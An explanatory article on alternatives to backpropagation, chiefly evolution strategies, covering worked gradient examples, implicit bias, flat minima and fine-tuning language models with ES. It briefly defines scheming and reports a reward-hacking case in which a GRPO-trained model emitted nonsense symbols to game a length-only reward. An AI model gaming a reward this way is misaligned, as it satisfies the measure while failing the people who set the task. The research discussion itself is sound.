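# Alternatives to backpropagation and what they would change about learned systems

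## What backpropagation does, and what can be put in its place

Backpropagation calculates how much each adjustable number in a neural network contributes to the network's error. Gradient descent then changes each number slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Almost every large neural network, including the language models behind chatbots, learns by repeating these two steps.

Some alternatives to backpropagation add random noise to a network and adjust it towards whichever changes helped, and others don't use an overall error at all. Most have been used only on small networks, though since 2025 a few have been applied to language models. Much of what researchers believe about trained networks, including why they do well on examples they have never seen and whether they could come to deceive their trainers, rests on arguments about gradient descent in particular. Those arguments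 might not apply to networks trained another way.

### One step of training, by hand

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights and adds up the products. The unit usually applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum, and the result is its activation, which the next layer takes as input. *Multilayer Perceptrons*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains that without the nonlinear function, any stack of layers is equivalent to a single linear layer, which cannot compute even the exclusive-or of two bits.

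Training starts from random weights. The loss is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the actual next word.

A network with one input x, one hidden unit, one output y and no nonlinearity is small enough to train on paper. It computes y = w2·w1·x. Let x = 1, w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 2. The hidden unit's activation, h = w1·x, is then 0.5, and the output is 1. If the target is 2 and the loss is half the squared error, the loss is ½·(1 − 2)² = 0.5.

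The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one per weight. Each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight rises and the others stay put, so a negative slope means that raising the weight helps. Backpropagation starts at the loss and works back towards the input:

1. The slope of the loss with respect to the output is y − 2 = −1.
2. Since y = w2·h, the slope for w2 is −1 · h = −0.5.
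3. For the same reason, the slope for the hidden activation h is −1 · w2 = −2.
4. Since h = w1·x, the slope for w1 is −2 · x = −2.

So the gradient is −2 for w1 and −0.5 for w2. Backpropagation gets these values from the chain rule of calculus and saves work by reusing intermediate results. The −2 at the hidden unit could be reused for every weight feeding into that unit and for any layer further down. Dive into Deep Learning's *Backpropagation* puts the backward pass at no more than about twice the arithmetic of one forward pass, even with hundreds of thousands of slopes to compute.

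Changing one weight slightly and rerunning the network gives nearly the same slope as backpropagation. Raising w1 to 0.51 changes the output to 1.02 and the loss to 0.4802. The loss falls by 0.0198 for a change of 0.01 in the weight, which gives a slope of −1.98. But each trial gives the slope for only one weight. *Local learning for stable backpropagation-free neural network training towards physical learning* (2026) points out that a network with a million weights would need a million forward passes for every training step, and a million weights is tiny by current standards.

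Gradient descent then uses the slopes to update the weights. From each weight it subtracts η times that weight's slope, where η, the learning rate, is a small positive number. With η = 0.1, w1 goes from 0.5 to 0.7 and w2 from 2 to 2.05. The output becomes 1.435, and the loss drops from 0.5 to about 0.16. With η = 1, both weights would become 2.5, the output would overshoot to 6.25, and the loss would rise to about 9. The slopes are accurate only close to the current weights, so training takes many small steps. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) reduces the computation by estimating the gradient at each step from a small random batch of the data.

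### Why look for anything else

To get the slope for w2, backpropagation needed h, so the forward pass had to store it. In a real network, that means storing every layer's activations for every example in the batch, and *Dive into Deep Learning* notes that the memory needed grows in proportion to batch size and depth. A method with no backward pass can discard each layer's activations once the next layer has used them. In backpropagation, each layer must also wait for the layer above to finish before starting its part of the backward pass, which *A projection-based framework for gradient-free and parallel learning* (2025) gives as a limit on running the work in parallel.

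Backpropagation also needs a usable slope at every step. A unit that either fires or stays silent has none, since its output is flat everywhere except at the threshold, where it jumps. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a survey of how neural models compute and learn, describe the usual workaround for networks of such spiking units, which is to treat the jump as a smooth curve during the backward pass. Dahal, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Dust*, object to requiring slopes at all. They argue that the field's architectures, optimizers and chips have all developed around this requirement. They also argue, more as a prediction than a finding, that search by trial might overtake backpropagation once computing power is plentiful enough.

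Some of the interest in alternatives comes from people who build unusual hardware. An analog device can run a forward pass through its own physics, but often there is no easy way to run that physics in reverse. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025), a thesis on one of the main alternatives, suggests that training rules which use only nearby signals may become practical at scale only on analog or brain-like chips. Al Mubasher and Awad observe that mainstream chips favour large, dense batches of matrix arithmetic, which is what backpropagation consists of, so some of its lead may come from the hardware.

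*Towards Biologically Plausible Computing* (Lv, Gu and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard objections to the idea that the brain learns by backpropagation. In the example above, the slope for w1 depended on the exact value of w2, and real neurons are unlikely to share the strengths of their connections so precisely. Backpropagation also needs an error for the network as a whole, and separate forward and backward phases. O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, traces the widespread scepticism to a 1989 paper by Francis Crick and thinks it is mistaken. On his account, the cortex approximates backpropagation. Activity first settles on a prediction, then shifts when the real outcome arrives, and the shift carries the error. He cites an experiment on neurons in vitro, whose connections strengthened when stimulation rose from 25 to 50 hertz within a fifth of a second, weakened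 when it fell from 50 to 25, and did not change at a steady 50. This is hard to explain with a rule that simply strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. If he is right, brains are weak evidence that rules unlike backpropagation can work.

The alternatives still lag far behind backpropagation in scale. In Al Mubasher and Awad's survey, the largest demonstrations use backpropagation or its close relatives.

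### Four choices that go under one name

People who use "backpropagation" loosely mean the entire training recipe, which combines four choices that can be made separately. The architecture is the arrangement of units and connections. The objective is the quantity that training should reduce, normally the loss over all the data. Credit assignment means working out how much each weight or activation contributed to the error, and strictly speaking this is all that backpropagation does. The optimizer turns those contributions into changes to the weights. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* makes a similar division into architecture, objective and learning rule, where the learning rule includes both credit assignment and the optimizer.

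Plain SGD is the simplest optimizer. Adam, long the usual choice for language models, divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of that weight's slopes. In the example, with a learning rate of 0.1, its first step would raise both weights by 0.1, although one slope is four times the other. Muon works on a whole matrix of weights at once and evens out the update across directions. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, has used it at trillion-parameter scale, according to *Dion3* (2026). All of these optimizers ordinarily take their slopes from backpropagation.

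It is also possible to replace backpropagation and keep the optimizer. Dust, the method that Dahal and colleagues propose, adds noise to the activations, measures how the loss changes, and uses the result to estimate the gradient for an ordinary optimizer. In the group's own benchmark, Q Labs' *Noise* (2026), Dust matched backpropagation when both used SGD but did worse when both used AdamW, a variant of Adam. A claim that a method "matches backpropagation" therefore means little unless we know which optimizer both used.

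The main alternatives replace different parts of the recipe:

| Method | What it replaces | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategies | Credit assignment, by adding noise to the weights and scoring the results | The overall loss, averaged over the noise; the optimizer |
| Activation perturbation | Credit assignment, by adding noise to the activations | The overall loss; the optimizer |
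| Random feedback | One ingredient of credit assignment, the weights on the backward route | The overall loss; the optimizer |
| Predictive coding | Credit assignment, by letting activations settle before the weights change | The target at the output; the optimizer |
| Forward-forward learning | The objective, since each layer gets its own | Slopes within a layer; the optimizer |
| Hebbian rules | The objective, credit assignment and usually the optimizer | The architecture |
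| Learned update rules | Usually the optimizer, sometimes credit assignment as well | Usually the objective |

### How far each rule departs from the gradient

Evolution strategies and activation perturbation are gradient estimators. They approximate the numbers backpropagation would give, −2 and −0.5, by measuring how the loss changes after a nudge, as we did with w1 above, but they nudge many weights or activations at once. A single estimate can be badly off, but averaging over more trials brings it closer. (Evolution strategies measure the slope of a loss smoothed by the noise, so their average can differ slightly from the exact gradient.) Both are zeroth-order methods, meaning they use only values of the loss and never its derivatives.

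Random feedback and predictive coding produce pseudo-gradients, updates that usually point roughly the same way as the gradient but differ from it even on average. Suppose the backward route in the example used a fixed weight of 1 in place of w2. The hidden unit would receive −1 instead of −2, and the update would use −1 for w1 and −0.5 for w2. Both values would have the right sign, but their ratio would be wrong, and averaging would not fix it. Predictive coding is a less clear case. Al Mubasher and Awad describe it as exact in certain limits and approximate otherwise, so how far it differs from the gradient depends on how one runs it.

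Forward-forward learning and Hebbian rules use local objectives, which are goals for a single layer or connection that depend only on signals available there. The basic Hebbian rule, as Lv and colleagues give it, changes a weight in proportion to the product of the activities at its two ends. For w1 that product is 1 · 0.5, whether the target is 2 or −2. Forward-forward learning does use derivatives, but only those of each layer's own score. For this reason, Al Mubasher and Awad separate it from Hebbian rules, which they call "non-gradient". That difference matters less here than the fact that neither rule follows the slope of the network's overall loss.

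Learned update rules, which come out of an automated search or a training process of their own, can land anywhere on this scale.

### What a different rule might change

In the example, any two weights whose product is 2 bring the loss to zero, such as 1 and 2, 0.5 and 4, or −1 and −2. The pair that training reaches depends on the rule. A training method's tendency to reach some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well is called implicit bias. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) surveys the subject.

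A result in his survey determines the final weights in the example. When gradient descent takes infinitesimally small steps, w2² − w1² never changes. It starts at 4 − 0.25 = 3.75, so training must end at about w1 = 0.93 and w2 = 2.15. A rule that always raised both weights by equal amounts, as Adam does on its first step, would end at about 0.85 and 2.35. A rule that could change only w2 would end at 0.5 and 4.

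All these pairs compute the same function, y = 2x, so the difference between them is harmless here. In a larger network, two settings of the weights can agree on every training example and disagree on the next input, so it matters which one training finds. Simplicity bias is an implicit bias towards functions that are simple by some stated measure, and a popular explanation of why networks generalize relies on it. Path dependence is how much the final network depends on the route training took, including the random starting weights and the order of the examples. Even the two-weight network has some path dependence, since the same tiny steps from a start of w1 = w2 = 1 would end with both weights at about 1.41.

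Inner alignment is how closely the goal a model pursues matches the objective its training rewarded. Scheming, also called deceptive alignment, means that a model behaves well in training because doing so serves a different goal it holds. Some arguments about how likely scheming is depend on which solutions gradient descent tends to reach.

There is decent evidence that even a modest change to the update rule affects the resulting network. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit dataset, one after another. They compared SGD, AdamW and Shampoo, an optimizer that takes some account of how weights affect one another. All three started from the same weights and used gradients from backpropagation. The Shampoo networks forgot less of the earlier tasks,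 and their hidden activations occupied fewer dimensions. These are toy networks, and Pascanu and colleagues describe the cases as closer to thought experiments. A related effect appears in language models. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reproduced a mismatch in which Muon does worse than Adam at fine-tuning a model that Adam pretrained, and traced it to the different implicit biases of the two optimizers.

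If a new optimizer can do this much, a new form of credit assignment or a new objective should do more. This suggests a testable hypothesis that the further a rule departs from the gradient of the overall loss, the less of what researchers know about gradient descent will apply to it. Gradient estimators should then produce networks much like backpropagation's, and local objectives might produce quite different ones, with pseudo-gradients somewhere in between. Pascanu and colleagues give one reason to expect this. A common explanation for why very large networks generalize is that training starts with weights near zero and stops at a nearby solution, so the weights stay small. This explanation assumes that the training method searches locally, and a rule that took very large jumps through the space of weights would not be biased toward nearby solutions.

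The expectation could still fail in either direction. An estimator can match the gradient on average and still lead to a different solution, because its noise differs from that of SGD. Some properties of trained networks may also come from the architecture or the data, in which case they would appear under any rule that can fit the data, however much it differs from the gradient.

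## Evolution strategies: perturbing the weights and optimizing a smoothed objective

Evolution strategies (ES) add random noise to all of a network's weights at once and compare many noisy copies to find which changes helped. The idea dates from the 1960s. The original version compared one parent with one altered offspring and kept the better of the two, as Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*. The version researchers now use on neural networks averages the noise from all the offspring, counting the noise from higher-scoring offspring more heavily, and keeps none of the offspring themselves.

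### One update, step by step

Let θ stand for the list of all the weights and f(θ) for the network's score, where higher is better. (To minimize a loss, take the score to be minus the loss.) The algorithm in Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, repeats four steps:

1. Draw n noise vectors ε₁, …, εₙ. Each contains one random number per weight, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
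2. Multiply each vector by the noise scale σ, add it to θ, and run the resulting copy to get its score, f(θ + σεᵢ).
3. Multiply each noise vector by its copy's score, average the results, and divide by σ.
4. Move θ a small step in that direction and throw the copies away.

As a formula, with learning rate α, the update is θ ← θ + α · (1/nσ) · Σ f(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ.

Salimans and colleagues ran the copies in mirrored pairs, one with ε and one with −ε, so that whatever the two scores have in common cancels. Two such pairs nearly recover the gradient in the two-weight network from the previous section, where w1 = 0.5, w2 = 2 and backpropagation gave slopes of −2 and −0.5. Let σ = 0.1 and let the first noise vector be (1, −1). The noisy copy has weights 0.6 and 1.9 and a loss of 0.370. Its mirror image has weights 0.4 and 2.1 and a loss of 0.673. Dividing the difference, −0.303, by 2σ gives a slope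 of about −1.515 along this direction. Multiplying that by the noise vector gives an estimate of −1.515 for w1 and +1.515 for w2, so w2 has the wrong sign. A second pair along (1, 1) gives −2.475 for both weights. The averages are −1.995 and −0.48, very close to the slopes from backpropagation.

The example worked out neatly because the two directions are perpendicular and there are only two weights. With random directions and many weights, the estimates are much worse. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculate the error for a single matrix of weights when the score changes linearly with the weights. With N directions, the squared error is about (number of weights)/N times the squared length of the gradient. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would need almost 17 million directions before the error shrank to the length of the gradient.

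ES can still make progress with far fewer perturbed copies than weights, because the errors at different steps point in unrelated directions and partly cancel, while the uphill parts add up. Dailey and colleagues trained an image classifier with 60,000 weights using only 16 copies per step, even though, by their formula, the sideways part of each step would be about 61 times as long as the uphill part. Salimans and colleagues also point out that the number of weights can overstate the difficulty. Feeding a linear model every input twice doubles its number of weights, but ES behaves exactly as before if we halve the noise scale and the learning rate.

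ES attracted Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI because it spreads easily over many machines. If each machine has the others' random seeds, it can regenerate their noise, so the machines need to exchange only one score per copy. A simulated humanoid took about 11 hours to learn to walk on one 18-core machine and 10 minutes on 1,440 cores. The group also compared ES on 51 Atari games with published results for A3C, a reinforcement learning method that uses backpropagation. ES did better on 23 games and worse on 28. It used roughly the same amount of computation but needed about three times as much game play. At first, noisy copies of a standard network tended to take the same action in some games whatever was on the screen, and ES worked well only after the group changed how the network normalized its activations.

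### What the averaged update climbs

Averaged over all possible noise, the score of a noisy copy is

J(θ) = E[f(θ + σε)],

where E means the average over ε. Salimans and colleagues describe J as a "Gaussian-blurred" version of f. ES climbs J, and this is where it can part ways with gradient descent.

To get the slope of J, write x for the weights of a noisy copy. J is then an integral over x of f(x) times the probability density of drawing x. The current weights θ appear only in the density, which is proportional to exp(−|x − θ|²/2σ²). Differentiating this with respect to θ multiplies it by (x − θ)/σ², which is ε/σ. Therefore

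∇J(θ) = (1/σ) · E[f(θ + σε) ε].

Step 3 of the algorithm estimates the right-hand side from a sample. The estimate doesn't require the derivative of f, so f can have jumps and flat stretches, and J will still be smooth.

To see how J differs from f, expand f around the current weights:

f(θ + σε) = f(θ) + σ ε·∇f(θ) + (σ²/2) εᵀHε + …

Here H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of f, which measure how quickly the slopes change. Now average over the noise. The second term vanishes because ε averages to zero. In the third term, the product of two different noise numbers averages to zero and the square of each averages to one, so only the diagonal of H remains. This gives

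J(θ) ≈ f(θ) + (σ²/2) · tr H,

where tr H, the trace, is the sum of the curvatures along the individual weights. At the top of a peak these curvatures are negative, so J is lower than f, and the sharper the peak the more it loses. When f is a loss, the same term raises sharp valleys, and ES prefers what researchers call flat minima.

*Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses a problem nearly the same as the two-weight network. At any exact solution, the trace is w1² + w2². Gradient descent with tiny steps reaches weights of 0.93 and 2.15, where the trace is about 5.5. Gradient descent leaves w2² − w1² unchanged, but the paper's result implies that under ES this difference shrinks on average at a rate of 2σ² per unit of training time. With σ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1, it halves about every 350 steps. Both weights drift towards 1.41, where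 the trace is 4, the lowest possible for a solution. If σ is close to zero, the drift almost stops. In the paper's simulation of a larger version with 200 weights, gradient descent and ES with vanishing noise both left the trace almost unchanged. More noise lowered it further but left a larger error in the loss.

Since all these solutions compute the same function, a preference for flat ones need not be a preference for different behaviour.

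The preference for flat solutions isn't unique to ES either. Zhang and colleagues prove that their noise-based method finds the flattest solutions when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), but the loss of a deep network isn't convex. When they fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, a language model with 355 million weights, both their method and gradient descent reduced the trace of the Hessian, and gradient descent usually reduced it more. They suspect that large learning rates push gradient descent towards flat regions.

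### A narrow peak against a broad one

The trace approximation becomes inaccurate once the noise is as wide as the peak. For bell-shaped peaks there is an exact formula. With a single weight, smoothing lowers a peak of height h and width s to h·s/√(s² + σ²).

Suppose the landscape has two peaks far apart, a narrow one of height 1 and width 0.1 and a broad one of height 0.8 and width 1.

| Noise scale σ | Narrow peak after smoothing | Broad peak after smoothing |
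|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.80 |
| 0.076 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.72 |

As σ rises past about 0.076, the maximum of J switches from the best point of f to a solution that is worse by 0.2 but tolerates noise. ES may not reach that solution, because it climbs from its starting point and the narrow peak is still a local maximum of J.

In *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) ran ES on several landscapes with two weights to show how it can behave differently from gradient ascent. One landscape was a hill with its summit cut out, leaving a hole where the score was zero. At σ = 0.16, ES settled in the middle of the hole, because most of the network's noisy copies landed on the high ground around it. At σ = 0.002, ES stopped at the edge of the hole, as ordinary gradient ascent did. On another landscape,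 the score rose along a narrowing path, and ES with large noise got stuck partway while gradient ascent reached the end. Large noise sometimes helped, for example by letting ES cross a gap with no slope because some copies landed on the far side.

### The noise scale in large networks

A real network has many more than two weights, so noise that is small for each weight can add up to a large change. The squared length of the noise added to a copy is a sum of d terms, one per weight, each averaging σ². The length is therefore about σ√d, so in a network with a million weights, σ = 0.01 moves each copy a distance of about 10.

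If a peak has width s in all d directions, smoothing applies the one-dimensional factor d times. The height becomes h·(1 + σ²/s²)^(−d/2), which is close to h·exp(−σ²d/2s²) when σ is much smaller than s. So we should compare σ√d with the width. A peak of width 1 keeps 99.5% of its height at σ = 0.1/√d, about 61% at σ = 1/√d, and almost nothing at σ = 10/√d. With a million weights, the narrow and broad peaks from the table would switch places near σ = 0.00007 instead of 0.076. Unless σ is of order 1/√d or larger, the penalty for sharpness is negligible. (This assumes that peaks are about equally sharp in every direction. Where most directions are nearly flat, the penalty is smaller and σ can be larger before it matters.)

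Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) prove in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* that the averaged ES update converges to the ordinary gradient of f if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d as networks grow. The theorem requires f to be smooth in some small region around the current weights, though f may have jumps elsewhere, and to grow no faster than a polynomial. The lengths of the weight vector and the gradient must also stay bounded as d increases. When σ is proportional to 1/√d, a difference from the gradient can remain however large the network is. They also show that when σ shrinks more slowly than 1/√d, the difference grows without limit for some cubic functions.

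The averaged ES update differs from the gradient because of third derivatives, since the update depends on the slope of the sharpness penalty, not its size. A quadratic function has the same curvature everywhere, so the penalty is constant and the averaged update equals the gradient for any σ. Noise changes the direction of training only where some nearby regions are sharper than others.

ES therefore selects for robust networks only as σ gets larger. With small enough σ, it is gradient ascent on f with a very noisy estimate of the gradient.

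### Whether trained networks show it

The best-known evidence that ES favors weights that tolerate perturbation in practice comes from an experiment by Lehman and colleagues on the simulated humanoid. They trained networks of about 167,000 weights by ES, by a genetic algorithm that copies and mutates the best performers, and by TRPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses gradients. All the networks walked about equally well, with scores around 6,000. The researchers then made 1,000 noisy copies of each of ten networks per method, at σ = 0.02, and divided the median score of the copies by the score of the original. The ES networks kept significantly more of their performance than the networks from either other method (p < 0.01).

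I̶t is a clean result but a narrow one.

The test used the same noise scale, 0.02, as the ES networks' training, so it measured roughly what ES had been optimizing, while TRPO never trained with noisy weights. The score also isn't adjusted for the size of the weights, and noise of a fixed size generally does less damage to a network with large weights. TRPO's networks were significantly more robust than the genetic algorithm's, so smoothing isn't the only source of robustness to noise. Lehman and colleagues left open whether this robustness carries over to anything more useful, such as coping with disturbances in the environment.

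Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues (2020), in *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences*, replied that the distinction fades in large networks. Finite differences, the textbook way to estimate a gradient, divides each change in score by the distance moved. In high dimensions, nearly all noise vectors have the same length, so this step divides nearly every change by about the same number, and the two methods give proportional updates. Both match the true gradient only if σ is small. Raisbeck and colleagues thought it unlikely that ES would work at all with larger noise, and knew of no evidence that it did.

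Dailey and colleagues have since found something close to that in a classifier with 60,000 weights. It learned to recognize handwritten digits from a random start at σ = 0.04, which gives a noise vector of length about 10. If the score changed linearly with the weights, half the perturbed copies would beat the parent. Partway through training almost none did, yet the parent kept improving. The same thing happened when the researchers fine-tuned language models.

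So ES works at noise scales where curvature is large, but this doesn't prove that its updates point away from the gradient. Since all the copies are about equally far from the parent, sharpness can worsen their scores by about the same amount, and this effect cancels when ES compares them. The humanoid experiment remains the more direct evidence of a difference in the final networks. Its noise vector had a length of about 8, but the theorem describes a limit and gives no threshold above which the preference should appear.

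### EGGROLL's cheaper noise

Until recently, ES was impractical for large models because it ran inefficiently on graphics processors (GPUs). A GPU is fast only if it uses each number it fetches from memory many times. Normally a batch of inputs shares one set of weights, so each weight is reused. Under ES, each copy of the model has its own noise matrix as large as the weight matrix, and each entry is used in only one multiplication. Sarkar and colleagues calculate that this gives less than one arithmetic operation per byte moved, while a modern GPU needs about 300 to run at full speed.

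Their method, EGGROLL, builds each noise matrix from two thin ones. For a weight matrix M with m rows and n columns, it draws a matrix A of size m × r and a matrix B of size n × r, and uses E = ABᵀ/√r as the noise. The rank r can be as low as 1, in which case A and B are single columns. Noise for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix then takes 8,192 random numbers instead of almost 17 million. For an input x, the noisy layer computes

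(M + σE)x = Mx + (σ/√r) · A(Bᵀx).

Multiplying by M takes a lot of compute but uses the same weights for every copy, and the correction takes little. EGGROLL reaches up to 91% of the speed of just running the model, and is about a hundred times faster than ordinary ES for models with a billion weights. Each copy gets only a very restricted kind of change, but the update sums many different ones, so it can change the matrix in any direction.

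Kaya and Hashemi calculated that, for a matrix of width 4,096, rank-one noise adds only 0.098% to the sampling variance of ordinary ES. They also found that low-rank noise distorts the averaged update by an amount proportional to σ²/r when σ is small. At rank one, this distortion is the same order in σ as the preference for flatness. They constructed an example, with a 2 × 2 matrix and σ = 1, in which the averaged update pushes the weights away from a true maximum. The distortion vanishes on quadratic functions and should be negligible when σ is small. But if the noise is large enough for flatness to matter, EGGROLL isn't exactly following the gradient of J either.

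### Training a language model from scratch

Sarkar and colleagues also used EGGROLL to pretrain a small language model that would be awkward to train by backpropagation. All its weights are 8-bit integers between −127 and 127. It has no separate activation functions, so its nonlinearity comes from clipping results that fall outside that range. The model is recurrent, reading text one character at a time and carrying a hidden state forward. Its 6 layers of width 256 contain about 4.9 million weights.

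The training rule was cruder than the ES formula. For each mirrored pair, it recorded only which copy did better. It then added up the noise across pairs, using each result as the sign, and moved a weight by one integer step only if that weight's total passed a threshold.

With 1,048,576 copies per update, the model reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte; guessing uniformly among the 256 byte values would give 8. A transformer of the same depth and width, trained by backpropagation on the same amount of data per step, reached 3.58. With a population of only two copies, the integer model did far worse on the same data.

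The run is good evidence that ES can pretrain a language model without gradients, but much weaker evidence that ES is better than backpropagation, because the two models also differ in architecture and number format. The transformer also used plain SGD, and Adam might well have closed the 0.18-bit gap. The largest ES run took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the transformer. Sarkar and colleagues present ES as a way to use extra computing power when data is scarce, but with four sequences of text per update, raising the population from 262,144 to 1,048,576 made almost no difference. The larger population helped only when each batch contained more data.

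## Evolution strategies for fine-tuning language models

Pretraining a small language model with EGGROLL took up to a million noisy copies per update. Fine-tuning, which teaches a narrower task to a model that has already learned language through backpropagation, seems to need only about 30.

When a program can check the answers, the usual way to fine-tune a language model is reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, the program scores them, and backpropagation makes the words in the better answers more probable. GRPO, a common version, compares each answer's score with those of other answers to the same question. PPO, an older version, usually trains a second network to predict the score. Evolution strategies (ES) score whole models instead, so they don't need to determine which words in an answer helped.

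### Thirty copies of a billion-weight model

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used ES to fine-tune all the weights of seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights each. The main task was Countdown, where a model must combine given numbers to hit a target. With 100, 50, 6 and 3, for example, it can reach 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They used the same settings for every ES run and searched for good settings for each reinforcement learning run. These are some of the results, as percentages of problems solved:

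| Model | Before fine-tuning | Better of PPO and GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

ES won on all seven models, but a later study did not reproduce its lead. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, ran the same ES code on the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model and got 53.0% on Countdown, against 56.4% for GRPO. That GRPO score is almost four times the one Qiu and colleagues reported for the same model and task. GRPO also beat ES in six of the seven other comparisons, usually by three or four points. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in the GRPO code, the settings or the scoring might explain the discrepancy.

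*DART-ES* (Sun, Wang et al., 2026) reports a similar near-tie on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Plain ES averaged 72.07% across five models, and GRPO averaged 73.26%. The paper's variant of ES, which gives more weight to problems the model rarely solves, reached 73.53% and used 21% to 51% less memory per GPU than GRPO.

Sarkar and colleagues fine-tuned a recurrent language model with 1.5 billion weights on Countdown. EGGROLL reached 35%, compared with 23% for GRPO on the same hardware in the same time. It also beat GRPO on GSM8K. But when training time is equal, results depend on speed as well as learning, and EGGROLL can generate many more answers in parallel because it stores nothing for a backward pass.

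MeZO, an earlier zeroth-order method from Malladi and colleagues (2023), also works on all the weights of a language model. It is close to ES with a single mirrored pair of copies per step. According to Qiu and colleagues, it saved a lot of memory but performed no better than other baselines.

Mirrored pairs may also be less useful for reasoning tasks. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* that mirrored pairs gave no advantage on GSM8K. On a task with fixed labels, both copies of the model process identical text, so much of the random error in their scores cancels. When each copy writes its own solution, one different word near the start can lead to very different solutions, and less of the error cancels.

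Qiu and colleagues also claim that ES is more stable than reinforcement learning and less prone to reward hacking, scoring well in a way the designers didn't intend. They trained the 7-billion-weight Qwen model to give short answers, with a reward that depended only on length. GRPO sometimes learned to output a few nonsense symbols unless the researchers added a strong enough penalty for moving away from the original model. ES never did this, even without a penalty. Its reward also varied less across four runs, with a standard deviation of 0.004 to 0.008, compared with 0.038 to 0.062 for GRPO.

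Their explanation is that ES optimizes the smoothed objective, so a hack that stops working under small changes to the weights will score poorly. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly, and smoothing doesn't protect against a hack that still works after those changes. One model trained on one task is also weak evidence that ES resists reward hacking in general.

### Why so few copies are enough

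Dailey and colleagues' formula implies that, with 30 copies and 7 billion weights, the sideways part of each ES update is about 15,000 times as long as the uphill part. ES can work here only if nearly all of that sideways movement is harmless.

Qiu and colleagues suspect the reason is low intrinsic dimension. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) showed that fine-tuning only a small set of coordinates can work as well as fine-tuning every weight. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) cites a later, more extreme case in which a model learned math reasoning tasks through updates to only 13 parameters.

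Low intrinsic dimension means that good solutions exist nearby, within a small subspace, but it doesn't quite explain why random movement outside that subspace does so little damage. A related idea, low-dimensional curvature, explains this. According to Gan and Isola's summary, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that a few directions account for most of the improvement in reward. If only 1,000 directions affected the reward, the sideways movement that mattered would be about six times as long as the uphill movement, rather than 15,000 times.

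Larger models also seem to need fewer copies. Ba and colleagues compared populations of 16 and 64 copies on GSM8K. After 300 updates, the reward with the smaller population was 0.035 lower for a model with half a billion weights, but only 0.003 lower for one with 3 billion.

Gan and Isola found that it's often possible to skip training. Their method, RandOpt, makes up to 5,000 noisy copies of a pretrained model, keeps the 50 that do best on a small training set, and chooses each answer by a vote among those 50. With the same amount of training compute, it mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and ES on models with up to 8 billion weights. The share of copies that beat the original rose steadily with model size across models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. The copies tended to specialize, so noise that helped on one task often hurt on another.

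Much of RandOpt's improvement comes from the vote, however. In *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training*, Zhang, Yang and Kasneci (2026) tested RandOpt on Countdown with the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model. The original model solved 6.7% of the problems, the best single copy solved 9.1%, and the vote of 50 copies solved 52.7%. Some of the improvement is also superficial. When Gan and Isola broke down RandOpt's score on GSM8K for a 3-billion-weight model, 19.0 percentage points came from putting answers in the expected format and 12.3 from solving problems the original had got wrong.

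Zhang, Yang and Kasneci wanted a single improved model instead of 50 copies that vote. They split the best noisy copies into two random halves and compared them. In all 25 combinations of model and task, the noise in the two halves varied along overlapping sets of directions, but the average direction was reproducible in only 10. Their method, CoRP, gives more weight to copies that are compatible with one another and merges them into one update. It raised scores by 8.1 points on average with only 500 copies. The overlap between the halves supports the low-dimensional account, since unrelated random improvements would not be expected to overlap.

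ES keeps improving a model even after random copies stop beating the parent, as it did with Dailey and colleagues' digit classifier, so good random copies can't fully explain why it works. When the group fine-tuned a language model on small Sudoku puzzles, shrinking the noise made some copies beat the parent again, but training made much less progress. Moving towards only the best copy also worked worse than averaging all 30. Abundant nearby improvements therefore help most at the start, and later progress depends on combining weak evidence from many bad copies.

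### Weight drift and forgotten skills

If most directions don't affect the reward, ES can drift along them unchecked. Abdi and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model on 200 Countdown problems and tracked its score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. Under ES, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 updates, but the HellaSwag score kept falling and ended about 10% below its best. Under GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed stable. After 500 updates, the ES weights had moved about 1,000 times as far from their original values as the GRPO weights had.

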